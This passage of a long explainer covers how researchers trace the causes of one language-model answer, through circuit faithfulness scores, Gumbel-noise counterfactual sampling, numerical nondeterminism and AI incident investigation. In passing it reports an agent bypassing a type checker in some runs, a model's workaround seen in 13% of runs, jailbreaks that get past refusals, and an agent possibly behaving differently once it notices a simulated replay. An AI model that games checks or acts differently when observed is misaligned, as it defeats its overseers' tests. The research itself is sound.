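To test this, Wu and Barez first had to replace the standard score for faithfulness. Let m be the model's logit difference on the prompt, m′ its logit difference on a comparison prompt, and c the logit difference that the circuit gives on the original prompt. The older score is

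(c − m′) / (m − m′).

In the Australia example, m is 0.4 and m′ is −1.4. A circuit that gives 0.1 scores 1.5/1.8, or 0.83, which is reasonable. A circuit that gives 2.2 scores 3.6/1.8, or 2, although its result is much further from the model's 0.4. The score is even less stable when the two prompts give similar results. If m′ were 0.3, the denominator would be only 0.1, and the circuit that gives 0.1 would score −2.

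On the gift task, the older faithfulness score mostly stays between 0 and 1. On multiple-choice exam questions it fluctuates widely, even when averaged over 152 questions. For one marketing question, Wu and Barez measured the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the others. The result was −0.04 for the model and 0.10 for the circuit, so the model gave the correct option slightly less probability than the average of the others, while the circuit gave it more. The older faithfulness score was 2.15. For someone investigating a false answer, this circuit is a failure because it doesn't reproduce the error.

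The new score is

1 − min(|m − c| / |m − m′|, 1).

This score equals 1 when the circuit exactly matches the model's result, treats overshooting and undershooting alike, and can't fall below 0. The circuit that gives 0.1 for the Australia prompt still scores 0.83, but the one that gives 2.2 now scores 0, as does the circuit for the marketing question.

### Ten tries at one question

Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit built from one prompt sometimes worked better on a second prompt than the circuit built from the second prompt did. They used this observation in a method called best-of-N sampling. For a multiple-choice question, another language model writes nine rewordings. EAP-IG scores the connections separately on the original and each rewording, which gives ten circuits of the same size. The method then tests all ten on the original question and keeps the most faithful one.

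The improved circuits scored about 0.6 on average with 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of those in Llama-3.2-1B, on questions from nine subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Circuits built from the original wording alone needed about 200,000 connections, more than half of the model, to match that score. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the best circuits with 5,000 connections, or 0.3% of the total, scored about 0.4.

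Wu and Barez describe a score of 0.6 as recovering about 60% of the model's performance on a question. More exactly, the circuit's result typically differs from the model's by 40% of the gap between the model's results on the original question and on the comparison prompt. Random circuits score between 0.1 and 0.2 on these questions, so 0.6 is a clear improvement, but it still leaves much unexplained.

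Explaining one question still relied to some extent on a class of prompts, since it took nine others. A circuit built from a rewording could hardly work on the original unless the model handled the two similarly. For the gift task, the nine others were different prompts from the dataset, with different names and details, rather than rewordings.

However, the method uses these prompts only to generate candidate circuits, and it selects among them using only the original question. Wu and Barez also tried averaging each connection's score over the question and its rewordings, which is how researchers find a circuit for a class. This did no better than using the original question alone. They suggest that averaging may have reduced the scores of connections that mattered only for the original wording. Averaging should have helped if only class-level explanations worked.

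### The risk of a lucky fit

Choosing the best of ten circuits raises the score even if all ten are worthless. Suppose each circuit's score were a random number between 0 and 1. The average circuit would score 0.5, but the best of ten would score 10/11, or about 0.91, on average. Wu and Barez use the same question to choose the best circuit and to report its score, so this selection effect may inflate the score they report.

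Wu and Barez's controls show that luck can't explain the whole improvement. On astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 connections. They also made new candidates by adding random noise to the original scores or randomly replacing some of the circuit's connections. Both methods produced some small, faithful circuits, which suggests that several tries help. Rewordings worked better still, so they contribute more than random variation.

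The circuits also have more in common than chance would produce. For one gift prompt, Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 connections each: the circuit for the whole task, the one from the prompt itself, and five from other prompts. All seven shared 66 connections. For seven random sets of 500 connections from GPT-2 Small, the expected number shared by all seven would be practically zero. This is good evidence of a common core, though defenders of class-level explanation would expect one too.

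Deleting the chosen circuit from the model is a less informative test. The rest of the model usually performs about as badly as a random circuit, which suggests that the deleted part was necessary. But deleting the poorer circuits found by other methods has the same effect, so the test can't distinguish a good circuit from a bad one.

The most useful check is an experiment that played no part in choosing the circuit. Wu and Barez took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 showed a strong gender bias, such as preferring "he" after "The doctor said that", and for which they had found a highly faithful circuit. They then switched off gender-related features found in the best and the worst of the ten circuits for each prompt. Switching off the features from the best circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst. The larger reduction lowered the bias in probability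 by only about 0.06, from an initial 0.54, so these features were far from the whole cause.

The 0.6 score is a valid measurement on this prompt, even if luck helped to find the circuit. But the model may not have produced the answer through these connections, even if they can reproduce it. An investigator could test this by holding back a comparison prompt when choosing the circuit. In the Australia case, they might choose the circuit using the shorter prompt as the comparison, then check whether it still reproduces the model's result when the comparison is the prompt about the Great Barrier Reef.

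Like other circuit methods, the query-circuit method handles only single-token answers. It also finds connections without interpreting them, and a person cannot read 5,000 unlabelled connections as an explanation.

### Tracing each prompt separately

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, a method that avoids both averaging and choosing among candidates. It traces a circuit from one run of one prompt, without a comparison prompt. It focuses on why each attention head reads from one position rather than another, which the original attribution graphs left out.

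Suppose a head at the final "is" in the Australia prompt reads mainly from "House". Before softmax, the head's score for this pair of positions is

x(is)ᵀ Ω x(House) = Σ σ(k) · (x(is) · u(k)) · (v(k) · x(House)),

where the x's are the running totals at the two positions and Ω is a matrix of the head's weights. The right-hand side splits the score into separate channels, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. In each channel k, the head looks for a direction u(k) at the position doing the reading and a matching direction v(k) at the position it might read from. The number σ(k) gives the strength of the channel.

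Since each running total is a sum of earlier components' outputs, ACC++ can treat what one component contributes to one channel as a possible signal. It ranks these signals by their estimated effect on the head's attention to "House" and removes them in that order, recalculating each time, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the ones that caused that attention. ACC++ repeats this process backwards from the components that affect the logits directly. For the gift task in GPT-2 Small, the resulting circuits had 154 connections on average, compared with 639 for the method's predecessor.

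Franco and colleagues traced many gift prompts separately and grouped them by the similarity of their circuits. In GPT-2 Small, the prompts fell into two clear families, depending on whether the recipient's name came first or second. In "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to", for example, the recipient, Anna, comes first. In Pythia-160M, the families were smaller and more numerous, and they depended on details of wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

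GPT-2 used the same name mover head in both families, but the head found the recipient's name in different ways. When the recipient came second, several earlier heads marked the name with a signal that Franco and colleagues' software labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient came first, this signal did not help, and the head relied on more general cues about parallel structure. A list of components would include this head in both cases but would not show this difference.

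Franco and colleagues represent a family by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. This is a sensible alternative to averaging, because the chosen circuit comes from a prompt the model actually processed, so it can't combine two mechanisms that never occur together.

The method has gaps that matter when explaining a false answer about a capital. It doesn't trace what led an MLP layer to produce a signal, and MLP layers seem to play a large part in recalling facts. A language model generates the labels, and 63% of them passed a test for being better than noise in GPT-2 Small, but only 31% did in the larger Gemma-2 2B. The families include only prompts that the models answered correctly, so this work doesn't show whether errors form families of their own.

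### Consistent or specific

For a circuit to explain a class of prompts, most of it should recur from one prompt to the next. It should also differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks, since otherwise it explains little about this task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested both properties on six tasks and five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* and found that circuits tend to have one but not both.

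They took 1,000 prompts per task and found a circuit for each prompt, made up of the top-scoring 10% of the model's parts. The circuit for the task contained every part that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP layers as the parts, and once with individual neurons. They also repeated the analysis with relevance patching in place of EAP-IG.

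The table's first column of figures gives consistency, which is the median share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The second gives specificity, which is how much more accuracy a model loses on a task when researchers disable that task's circuit instead of another task's.

| Parts and method | Consistency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
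| Heads and MLP layers, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The circuits are stable at the level of attention heads and MLP layers, but mostly not specific to a task. Disabling the addition circuit hurts performance on science questions about as much as disabling the science circuit does. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLP layers. A component-level circuit for the answer "Sydney" might therefore look much like one for an addition problem.

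Neurons have the opposite problem. More than 95% of a typical prompt's neurons are not in the task's circuit. The model may process each prompt differently, or single-prompt scores may be too noisy to identify the same neurons twice, and the results don't show which. In most tasks, the few neurons that do recur clearly matter. The exceptions are the gift task, where disabling them didn't affect accuracy, and a Boolean logic task, where disabling them did little more damage than disabling the same number of other neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, readable features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

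In one comparison, the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and relevance patching produced component-level circuits for the same task that shared 23% of their combined components, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. This is a concern whether a circuit is meant to explain one answer or a class of prompts.

The work on name order suggests one solution, which is to check what information a component carries as well as whether it takes part. The same head can promote "cities" on one task and "companies" on another. If we compare circuits only by which heads take part, these look like the same mechanism. Comparing them by neurons may instead make two versions of one mechanism look unrelated.

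### Evidence about one case and about many

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) separate them in *Position* using Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a correlation, intervening, and asking what would have happened in a particular case. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, which users sometimes bypass with prompts called jailbreaks.

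| Finding | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| An activation predicts refusals across many prompts | Someone can read refusal from this layer | This layer produces refusals |
| Changing the activation changes the refusal rate on a set of prompts | The change affects refusals under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
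| On one successful jailbreak, changing the activation would have led to a refusal | The change would have prevented this harmful answer | The change would prevent others |

The second finding is an average and the third is about one run, so neither implies the other. A change could raise the refusal rate from 60% to 80% without affecting the model's response to the prompt under investigation. Joshi and colleagues also reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. A common example was calling a circuit "the" circuit for a behaviour when the experiments hadn't ruled out others.

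Joshi and colleagues consider claims about single cases the hardest to establish, calling them "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a network whose weights are available, because an investigator can rerun the same prompt with one head's output replaced. They are right that the claim is incomplete until someone states what stays fixed. If head B acts as a backup for head A, replacing A alone gives a different result from replacing A while freezing B. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. Once the investigator has specified the intervention, a claim about one prompt needs only one run, while a general claim needs many prompts and a reason to think that new ones will be similar.

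An account of one run can be tested even if it doesn't apply to every question about capitals, because it predicts the results of other experiments on the same run. For example, the swap from the prompt about Turkey could show that a head doesn't carry the landmark's city.

### Families of prompts

A family of prompts that share a mechanism seems like a natural compromise, though such families are hard to find. A family is large enough to provide new prompts for testing, and if the grouping is right, its circuit describes what happens in actual runs.

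Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts before looking for circuits. Their software records which connections matter on each prompt, groups prompts with similar patterns, and finds a circuit for each group. When a dataset mixed different tasks, the software separated them perfectly without being told which task each prompt came from. Within a single task, it mostly separated the variants in the 7 pairs where each variant's circuit had failed on the other. In 4 of these 7 pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, compared with 2 when prompts were grouped at random. On the other pairs of variants, outside these 7, the software was not consistently better than random grouping.

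That is a modest success, and Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses to test. The software depends on scores from single prompts, so it is subject to the noise that averaging is meant to remove. Nobody has yet settled how to assign a new prompt to an existing group, which an investigator would need to do first.

Even if prompts were sorted perfectly into families, we could use the families to answer the Australia question in only some cases. If the two prompts belonged to different families, the explanation could be that the Opera House phrase switched the model from recalling a capital to naming a landmark's city. If they belonged to the same family, they would share a mechanism and differ in how strongly each part acted. A landmark head might add 1.0 to the logit for "Sydney" in one run and nothing in the other, and we could find that only by measuring those two runs.

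Prompt families are therefore most useful for testing an explanation of one answer, not for replacing it. An investigator can start from the prompt that failed, find what changed the answer in that run, and then reword the prompt in ways that keep the landmark and the error. If the same head has the same effect on most of the rewordings, the explanation covers a family, and a repair has a good chance of working on more than one prompt. If the effect disappears when the wording changes, the original finding may still be true, but it is a poor basis for changing the model.

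## Whether one sampled answer has a cause beyond chance

Even a perfect account of the heads and neurons behind "Sydney" can explain only why that answer has a probability of 0.6. On the same prompt, with the same activations, the software would still draw "Canberra" in 40% of runs. Since nothing inside the network differs between runs that give different answers, activation patching can explain the probabilities but not why a user got one answer rather than the other.

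Because each answer is drawn at random, one run of each prompt, as in the original pair, is also poor evidence that the Opera House phrase made any difference. The chance of getting "Sydney" from the longer prompt and then "Canberra" from the shorter one is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. But running the longer prompt twice would give the same two answers, in the same order, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

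The explanation of a sampled answer can go beyond chance, because a computer's random draws are not really random. A pseudo-random number generator calculates them from a starting state. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that we can reproduce a sampled run by fixing this state along with the weights, the prompt, the sampling method and the numerical details of the hardware. The draw is then another input to the calculation, so we can change the prompt, keep the draw, and ask what the same run would have produced.

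### Adding noise to the logits

To do this, we need to separate the draw from the probabilities. A method called the Gumbel-max trick adds a random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total:

token = argmax [z(i) + g(i)], with g(i) = −ln(−ln u(i)).

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, and each u(i) is a separate random number between 0 and 1. The noise g(i) follows a Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. Oberst and Sontag (2019) used this method in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* to investigate whether particular patients would have fared differently under another treatment policy. Two groups applied it to language models in 2024.

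Suppose again that "Sydney" and "Canberra" share all the probability, and let d be Canberra's noise minus Sydney's. "Sydney" is sampled whenever d is smaller than its logit lead over "Canberra", which is 0.41 on the longer prompt and −1.39 on the shorter one. These two leads divide the possible values of d into three ranges.

| Value of d | Share of draws | Longer prompt | Shorter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
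| Below −1.39 | 20% | Sydney | Sydney |
| −1.39 to 0.41 | 40% | Sydney | Canberra |
| Above 0.41 | 40% | Canberra | Canberra |

A user who saw "Sydney" on the longer prompt had a draw from one of the first two rows, which make up 60% of all draws. That 60% consists of 40% where removing the phrase would have changed the answer and 20% where the user would still have seen "Sydney". The probability that removing the phrase would have changed this user's answer is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.6 = 2/3.

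If we instead run the shorter prompt with fresh noise, it gives "Canberra" with probability 0.8. The figure of 2/3 is lower because it applies to the run that has already happened. That run's answer, "Sydney", rules out the last row, where the noise favoured Canberra most, so the remaining draws lean towards Sydney.

*Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) gives a legal example of the same difference. An insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a woman's cancer scans, she dies, and a court wants to know whether the scans would have saved her. Survival rates for patients in general don't take into account how soon she died. A patient who died soon after the refusal probably had a more aggressive cancer than one who died two years later, so the scans were less likely to have saved her.

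The 2/3 also reflects our ignorance of the noise, not any chance left in the run. We would know that the phrase made the difference if a log showed that d was −0.8, and that it didn't if d was −2.

### Working back from the text to the noise

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, save the state of the random number generator before each token so that they can recreate the noise later. Each saved state takes only 16 whole numbers in the PyTorch library, while storing the noise itself would take one number for every token in the vocabulary at every step. Saving one seed for the whole answer is not enough, because an edit that changes the number of tokens can change which random draws the later tokens get.

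Usually nobody has saved the random noise used in sampling. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how an investigator who has the model can infer plausible noise from the text alone.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and text to get the logits at each position.
2. Draw a total (logit plus noise) for the token that actually appeared, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by ln Σ exp(z(j)).
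3. Draw a total for every other token, rejecting any value above the winner's.
4. Subtract the logits from the totals to get the noise.

In the Australia example, we can use the log probabilities as logits, which makes the shift in the second step zero. Suppose the draws give totals of 0.50 for "Sydney" and −0.70 for "Canberra". Subtracting ln 0.6 and ln 0.4 leaves noise of 1.01 and 0.22. On the shorter prompt, the totals become ln 0.2 + 1.01 = −0.60 for "Sydney" and ln 0.8 + 0.22 = −0.01 for "Canberra", so the answer changes from "Sydney" to "Canberra".

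This is one possible history, not the true one. Repeating the procedure many times would give "Canberra" in about two-thirds of the samples, the same figure as before.

### Regenerating text with the same noise

Ravfogel and colleagues used their method to test how precisely researchers can edit a model. One edit changed GPT2-XL's weights so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had mentioned the Louvre and Paris, inferred the sampling noise behind each one, and regenerated it from that noise with the edited model. The edited model placed the museum in Rome in 54.6% of cases and still in Paris in the rest.

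The edit also made unintended changes. In one sentence, it moved the museum's founding from 1308 to 1108 and changed its founder to a pope. On 500 unrelated sentences begun with words from Wikipedia, the edits to facts changed about 10% to 15% of the text, and the other interventions changed more. Sampling again with fresh noise would have altered those sentences even without an edit, so comparing ordinary samples couldn't have shown which changes came from the edit.

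Chatzi and colleagues changed the text instead of the model. They took answers to 2,000 questions, replaced one token in each answer, and regenerated everything after it. They did this twice per answer, for 4,000 sequences, and compared text regenerated with the original noise to text regenerated with fresh noise. In both models they tested, the regenerated text was closer to the original answer when they reused the original noise.

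Their most striking example is a short story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and loses everything. When they renamed her Maeve and kept the same sampling noise, the story stayed the same for a sentence and a half after the opening, then diverged and ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words. With new noise, the story about Maeve diverged almost at once, and nobody could have told whether the name or the new noise was responsible.

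The same method can reveal effects that don't show up in averages. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 invent census records and kept 114 of them. Men and women in these records had the same median income. The researchers then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same noise. Income stayed the same or fell for most people who were originally men, and stayed the same or rose for most who were originally women.

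Researchers have since found other uses for shared noise. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave several models the same noise so that none would do better through luck. On standard benchmarks, they reached the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples. When another model judged pairs of answers, however, sharing the noise changed the win rates, and they prove that it can also change the rankings. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes a system that recovers the noise behind a piece of student writing, then replays it with a changed model input to produce a counterfactual version of the writing.

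### Other samplers, other answers

All these results assume Gumbel noise, but other ways of drawing a token give the same probabilities. The four samplers in the table all produce "Sydney" 60% of the time on the longer prompt and 20% on the shorter one, but they differ in what a user who saw "Sydney" would have seen with the other prompt.

| How the software draws | Probability that the edit would have changed "Sydney" |
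|---|---|
| Gumbel noise, the same for both prompts | 2/3 |
| One random number, with tokens in a fixed order | 2/3 |
| One random number, with the likeliest token first | 1 |
| Separate, unrelated noise for each prompt | 0.8 |

In the third row, the software divides the range from 0 to 1 among the tokens and picks the token whose part contains the random number. "Sydney" comes first on the longer prompt and takes everything below 0.6, while "Canberra" comes first on the shorter prompt and takes everything below 0.8. Any number that gave "Sydney" on the longer prompt would therefore have given "Canberra" on the shorter one.

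No experiment that only counts answers can distinguish these samplers, so the 2/3 is partly a convention, but choosing a different sampler can only raise it. The shorter prompt gives "Sydney" in 20% of draws, compared with 60% for the original, so at most a third (0.2/0.6) of the original "Sydney" answers could have stayed the same after the edit. The probability that the phrase made the difference is therefore at least 2/3 for any sampler. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) derives the same kind of limit for more complex systems.

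Oberst and Sontag proposed a requirement, counterfactual stability, to exclude the stranger samplers. If an edit multiplies the original token's probability by at least as much as it multiplies another token's, the other token can't replace the original. For example, if a model chose "A" with probability 0.6 over "B" with probability 0.4, and an edit raises "A" to 0.7, the answer must remain "A". The last two rows of the table violate this, because a user who saw "Canberra" on the longer prompt might have seen "Sydney" on the shorter one, even though the edit made "Canberra" more likely. With only two tokens, every sampler that meets the requirement gives 2/3.

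With more tokens, stability no longer determines the answer. Haugh and Singal showed that Gumbel noise is not the only stable choice, and *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) describes a family of alternatives. Haugh and Singal also question whether stability is always the right requirement. In one example, a treatment raises the chance of the best outcome from 0.5 to 0.6, lowers the chance of a middling one from 0.3 to 0.2, and leaves the chance of a bad one at 0.2. Stability allows for the possibility that an untreated patient with a middling outcome would have had a bad one under treatment, even if doctors know that the treatment never harms anyone.

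Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise with a theorem. If there are more than two tokens and each token's noise is drawn independently from the same distribution, only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities. They accept, however, that the assumption behind the theorem rests on precedent in research on human decisions.

Assuming shared Gumbel noise is much easier to defend for language models than for patients, because someone wrote the sampler and can look up how it works. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that PyTorch's default sampler implements the Gumbel-max method, so for a model that uses it, the assumption describes the actual program. Users of a commercial service usually can't check which sampler it uses.

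Even if we know how the sampler works, we don't know that the edited prompt would have been sampled with the same noise. On a busy server, the random number generator might have been in a different state when a request with different words arrived. If the question is what the user would have seen after typing the shorter prompt, 0.8 may be the better answer. We choose to keep the noise fixed to isolate the effect of the phrase, much as a researcher holds a backup head fixed to isolate the effect of another head.

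### Causes that only raise the probability

Another approach is to accept the chance and ask whether an event can cause an outcome without guaranteeing it. *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* (Fenton-Glynn, 2016) adapts an early version of Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual cause, which Halpern later simplified. It replaces the but-for test with a test of whether the outcome would have been less likely without the event.

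This can't be the whole definition, because a cause can make its own effect less likely. In Fenton-Glynn's example, Corleone orders Sonny to shoot a police chief, and Barzini separately orders Turk to do the same. Sonny obeys with probability 0.9, and if he shoots, he hits with probability 0.5. Turk gets a chance only if Sonny doesn't shoot. He then shoots with probability 0.9, and if he shoots, he hits with probability 0.9. What actually happens is that Sonny shoots and kills the chief.

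With Corleone's order, the probability of death was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.531. Without it, the better marksman would have had the chance to shoot, and the probability would have been 0.81. Corleone's order therefore caused the death even though it made death less likely. Barzini's order raised the probability from 0.45 to 0.531 but did not cause the death, since Turk never fired.

Fenton-Glynn's solution has two main conditions. The first is that, with some other variables W held at chosen values w, the event must raise the probability of the outcome:

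P(outcome | do(X = x, W = w)) > P(outcome | do(X = x′, W = w)).

If we hold fixed that Turk doesn't shoot, Corleone's order raises the probability of death from about 0 to 0.45. The second condition is that the probability must stay higher than it would be without the event when any of the steps between the event and the outcome are fixed at their actual values. Barzini's order fails this condition because the step between his order and the death is Turk shooting, and Turk did not shoot.

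When the answer is one word, the Opera House phrase passes both tests. It raised the probability of "Sydney" from 0.2 to 0.6, and every step from the phrase to the logits took place. It therefore counts as a cause of "Sydney" whatever the sampling noise was, including in the third of cases where "Sydney" would have appeared without the phrase.

This verdict conflicts with the same-noise answer only if the draw is known. Once the draw d is in the causal model, no chance remains, and a phrase that made no difference at d = −2 fails the but-for test. If the draw is lost, Fenton-Glynn's definition still lets us call the phrase a cause, but this does not imply that the model would have answered "Canberra" without the phrase.

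The second condition matters more for long answers, where a process can start and then stop by chance. Suppose the phrase makes the model open its answer with a remark about the Opera House 80% of the time. The answer names Sydney as the capital with probability 0.7 after that remark and 0.2 otherwise, so the total probability is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Without the phrase, the remark never appears and the probability of "Sydney" is 0.2.

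If the model makes the remark and then says "Sydney", the phrase is a cause. If it skips the remark and says "Sydney" anyway, the phrase is not a cause, because without the remark the probability is 0.2 with or without the phrase. Fenton-Glynn calls this kind of failure "fizzling". An investigator who knew only that the phrase raises the error rate would give both users the same explanation, which would be wrong for the second.

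In the first user's answer, the most important random draw may have come in the opening words, well before "Sydney". The effect can be much larger for an agent. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that might respond to the same message by asking a question, checking an account or passing the case to a person. A different token can lead to a different action, which returns different information, and every later step builds on that information. This is one way the same prompt can lead a model to bypass a type checker in one run but not in the next.

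### The same prompt at temperature zero

Developers can remove the random draw by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before softmax, and at zero the software instead picks the highest-scoring token. In the Australia example, the longer prompt would then always give "Sydney" and the shorter one "Canberra", so the phrase would pass the but-for test outright.

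In practice, the same prompt can still give different answers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a model may produce different tokens when it processes a prompt alone than when it processes it in a batch with other requests. The difference comes from rounding. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is rounded away, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. On fast hardware, the order of additions depends partly on the size of the batch, so other people's requests can slightly change the logits. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab considers this a primary reason why most commercial models appear to vary at random.

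The differences are small and depend on the number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the probability of the top token varied on competition maths problems. For Llama 3.1 on two graphics processors, the standard deviation was about 0.0054 in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and about 0.0006 in FP16, which keeps more digits. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, which includes both figures for "Sydney".

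With the noise held fixed, a shift of half a percentage point would rarely change a one-word answer, but a long answer is more likely to change. If each token had a one in a thousand chance of changing, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of changing somewhere. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports a test of OpenAI's service with fixed seeds over thousands of completions, in which differences were sparse and concentrated at a few token positions.

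Software can prevent this variation by always adding numbers in the same order, though this makes it somewhat slower. Otherwise, a prompt on which "Sydney" and "Canberra" are almost tied could give either answer at temperature zero. Two such runs could differ because the server was handling a different number of other people's requests, and neither the prompt nor the draw would explain the difference.

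## What an incident investigation needs from an explanation

Someone investigating a real incident may start with only a screenshot, whereas researchers who study an answer like "Sydney" start with the prompt, the weights and the sampler. An investigator who suspects that a rounding difference changed an answer also needs to know which hardware and software the server used, and often nobody has recorded this.

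Ezell and colleagues define an incident as an event in which the use of an AI agent directly or indirectly causes harm. The investigator first has to establish what happened and reproduce it, then separate the model's contribution from those of the system prompt, retrieved documents, tools and software version. The explanation should also point to a remedy, help estimate how often the problem will recur, and convince people who have good reason to doubt it.

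### Contributing factors

Aviation accident investigators usually look for several causes rather than a single root cause. One tool they use, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that made them likely, poor supervision, and the influence of the organisation. Suppose a tired pilot misreads an instrument and lands short of the runway. The misreading is the unsafe act, and the fatigue is a condition that made it likely. A supervisor had scheduled too many night flights because the airline had cut its staff. Changing any one of these might have prevented the accident.

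Ezell and colleagues adapt this approach to AI agents, with three groups of factors.

- System factors are the same every time someone uses the agent. They include training data, training methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its users and tools.
- Contextual factors belong to one occasion, such as a vague task, a broken tool or a misleading web page.
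- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. The term doesn't imply that the model has a human-like mind.

For example, a coding assistant that adds payments to a website might overlook existing code, misunderstand what a subscription is, build its own form for card numbers when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling. Labelling failures in this way helps investigators find patterns across many incidents, but the labels mostly describe a failure without explaining it. We could label the answer "Sydney" a failure to give enough weight to the word "capital" and still not know why the model gave that answer.

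In May 2025, Grok kept raising "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. Its developer attributed this to a change in the system prompt, which is outside the network. Ezell and colleagues quote a company statement saying that the change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

The pattern of errors was already evidence that the cause was in the system prompt. The same topic came up in conversations about other things, which one user's words can't explain, but the system prompt is part of every conversation. An investigator who had only the visible part of one transcript would have searched it for a trigger and found none. Activation patching or an attribution graph might have traced the topic to the system prompt, but only if the investigator had the text of that prompt, and reading it would have been quicker.

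The prompt change was probably not the only factor. The instruction concerned one topic, but the model seems to have applied it where nobody had raised that topic, which is a weakness in how it follows instructions. An investigator using HFACS would also ask who at the company could edit the prompt and whether anyone had to check the edit. Restoring the old prompt ends the incident, but these other factors affect whether the next bad edit causes another.

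### What replay requires

Replay means running the same model again under the conditions of the incident. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that replaying a coding agent's run takes at least the full message history and snapshots of the file system, and that even these may not be enough. Ezell and colleagues add the exact model version, the temperature, the random seeds and the state of any tools. The table shows what each record is for and who is likely to have it.

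| Record | Use in an investigation | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, with system prompt, retrieved text and tool results | Rebuild the exact input | The developer, or the company offering the service |
| Chain of thought | Form hypotheses | The developer or that company, but often not the user |
| File snapshots | Restore the agent's working environment | Whoever ran the agent |
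| Exact model version and scaffolding code | Run the same system | The developer, and the company offering the service for its own code |
| Temperature, seeds and other sampler settings | Recover or estimate the random draws | Whoever ran the model |
| Tool versions, tool state and error messages | Check whether a tool failed | The user, the company offering the service or the tool's operator |

Many of these records contain private or commercial information. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that an incident report include only the less sensitive ones, such as the model version, the sampler settings and a redacted log. Developers would keep the rest and show it to investigators on request. They should also keep a log of changes to the model and its scaffolding, which would have been the most useful record in the Grok case.

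Records can disappear before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default. If one of these customers discovers a harmful answer, it may be impossible to replay. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent handles money or has access to a user's accounts. This seems a reasonable compromise with privacy, since these agents' mistakes can take longer to notice and do more harm.

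Live services are harder to replay, because an agent may have read a web page that has since changed, or bought something that is now out of stock. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests using a language model to simulate the missing replies, but the investigator then has to consider whether the agent behaved differently because it noticed the simulation.

Without a record of the random draws, the investigator can only check whether the behaviour appears again at a similar rate. For a workaround that occurs in 13% of runs, like the one by Kimi K2 Thinking, 22 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For an action that occurs once in 1,000 runs, a 95% chance takes about 3,000 runs. Failing to see a rare action in 50 replays therefore doesn't show that the original record is wrong.

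### Access for outsiders

Someone who wants to edit the prompt and rerun the model only needs to query the right version. Activation patching also requires access to the network's internals, which developers of commercial models rarely give to outsiders. Ezell and colleagues propose that investigators of severe incidents should be able to work at the developer's offices or through a special interface that exposes the internals. They also suggest joint programmes like the one in which the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

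This kind of access could make it much easier to check a developer's explanation. But the access would go to investigators of severe incidents, and a user who received a harmful answer would gain no right to the records. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California's two laws on AI auditing don't require developers to be audited.

### Separating the model from its surroundings

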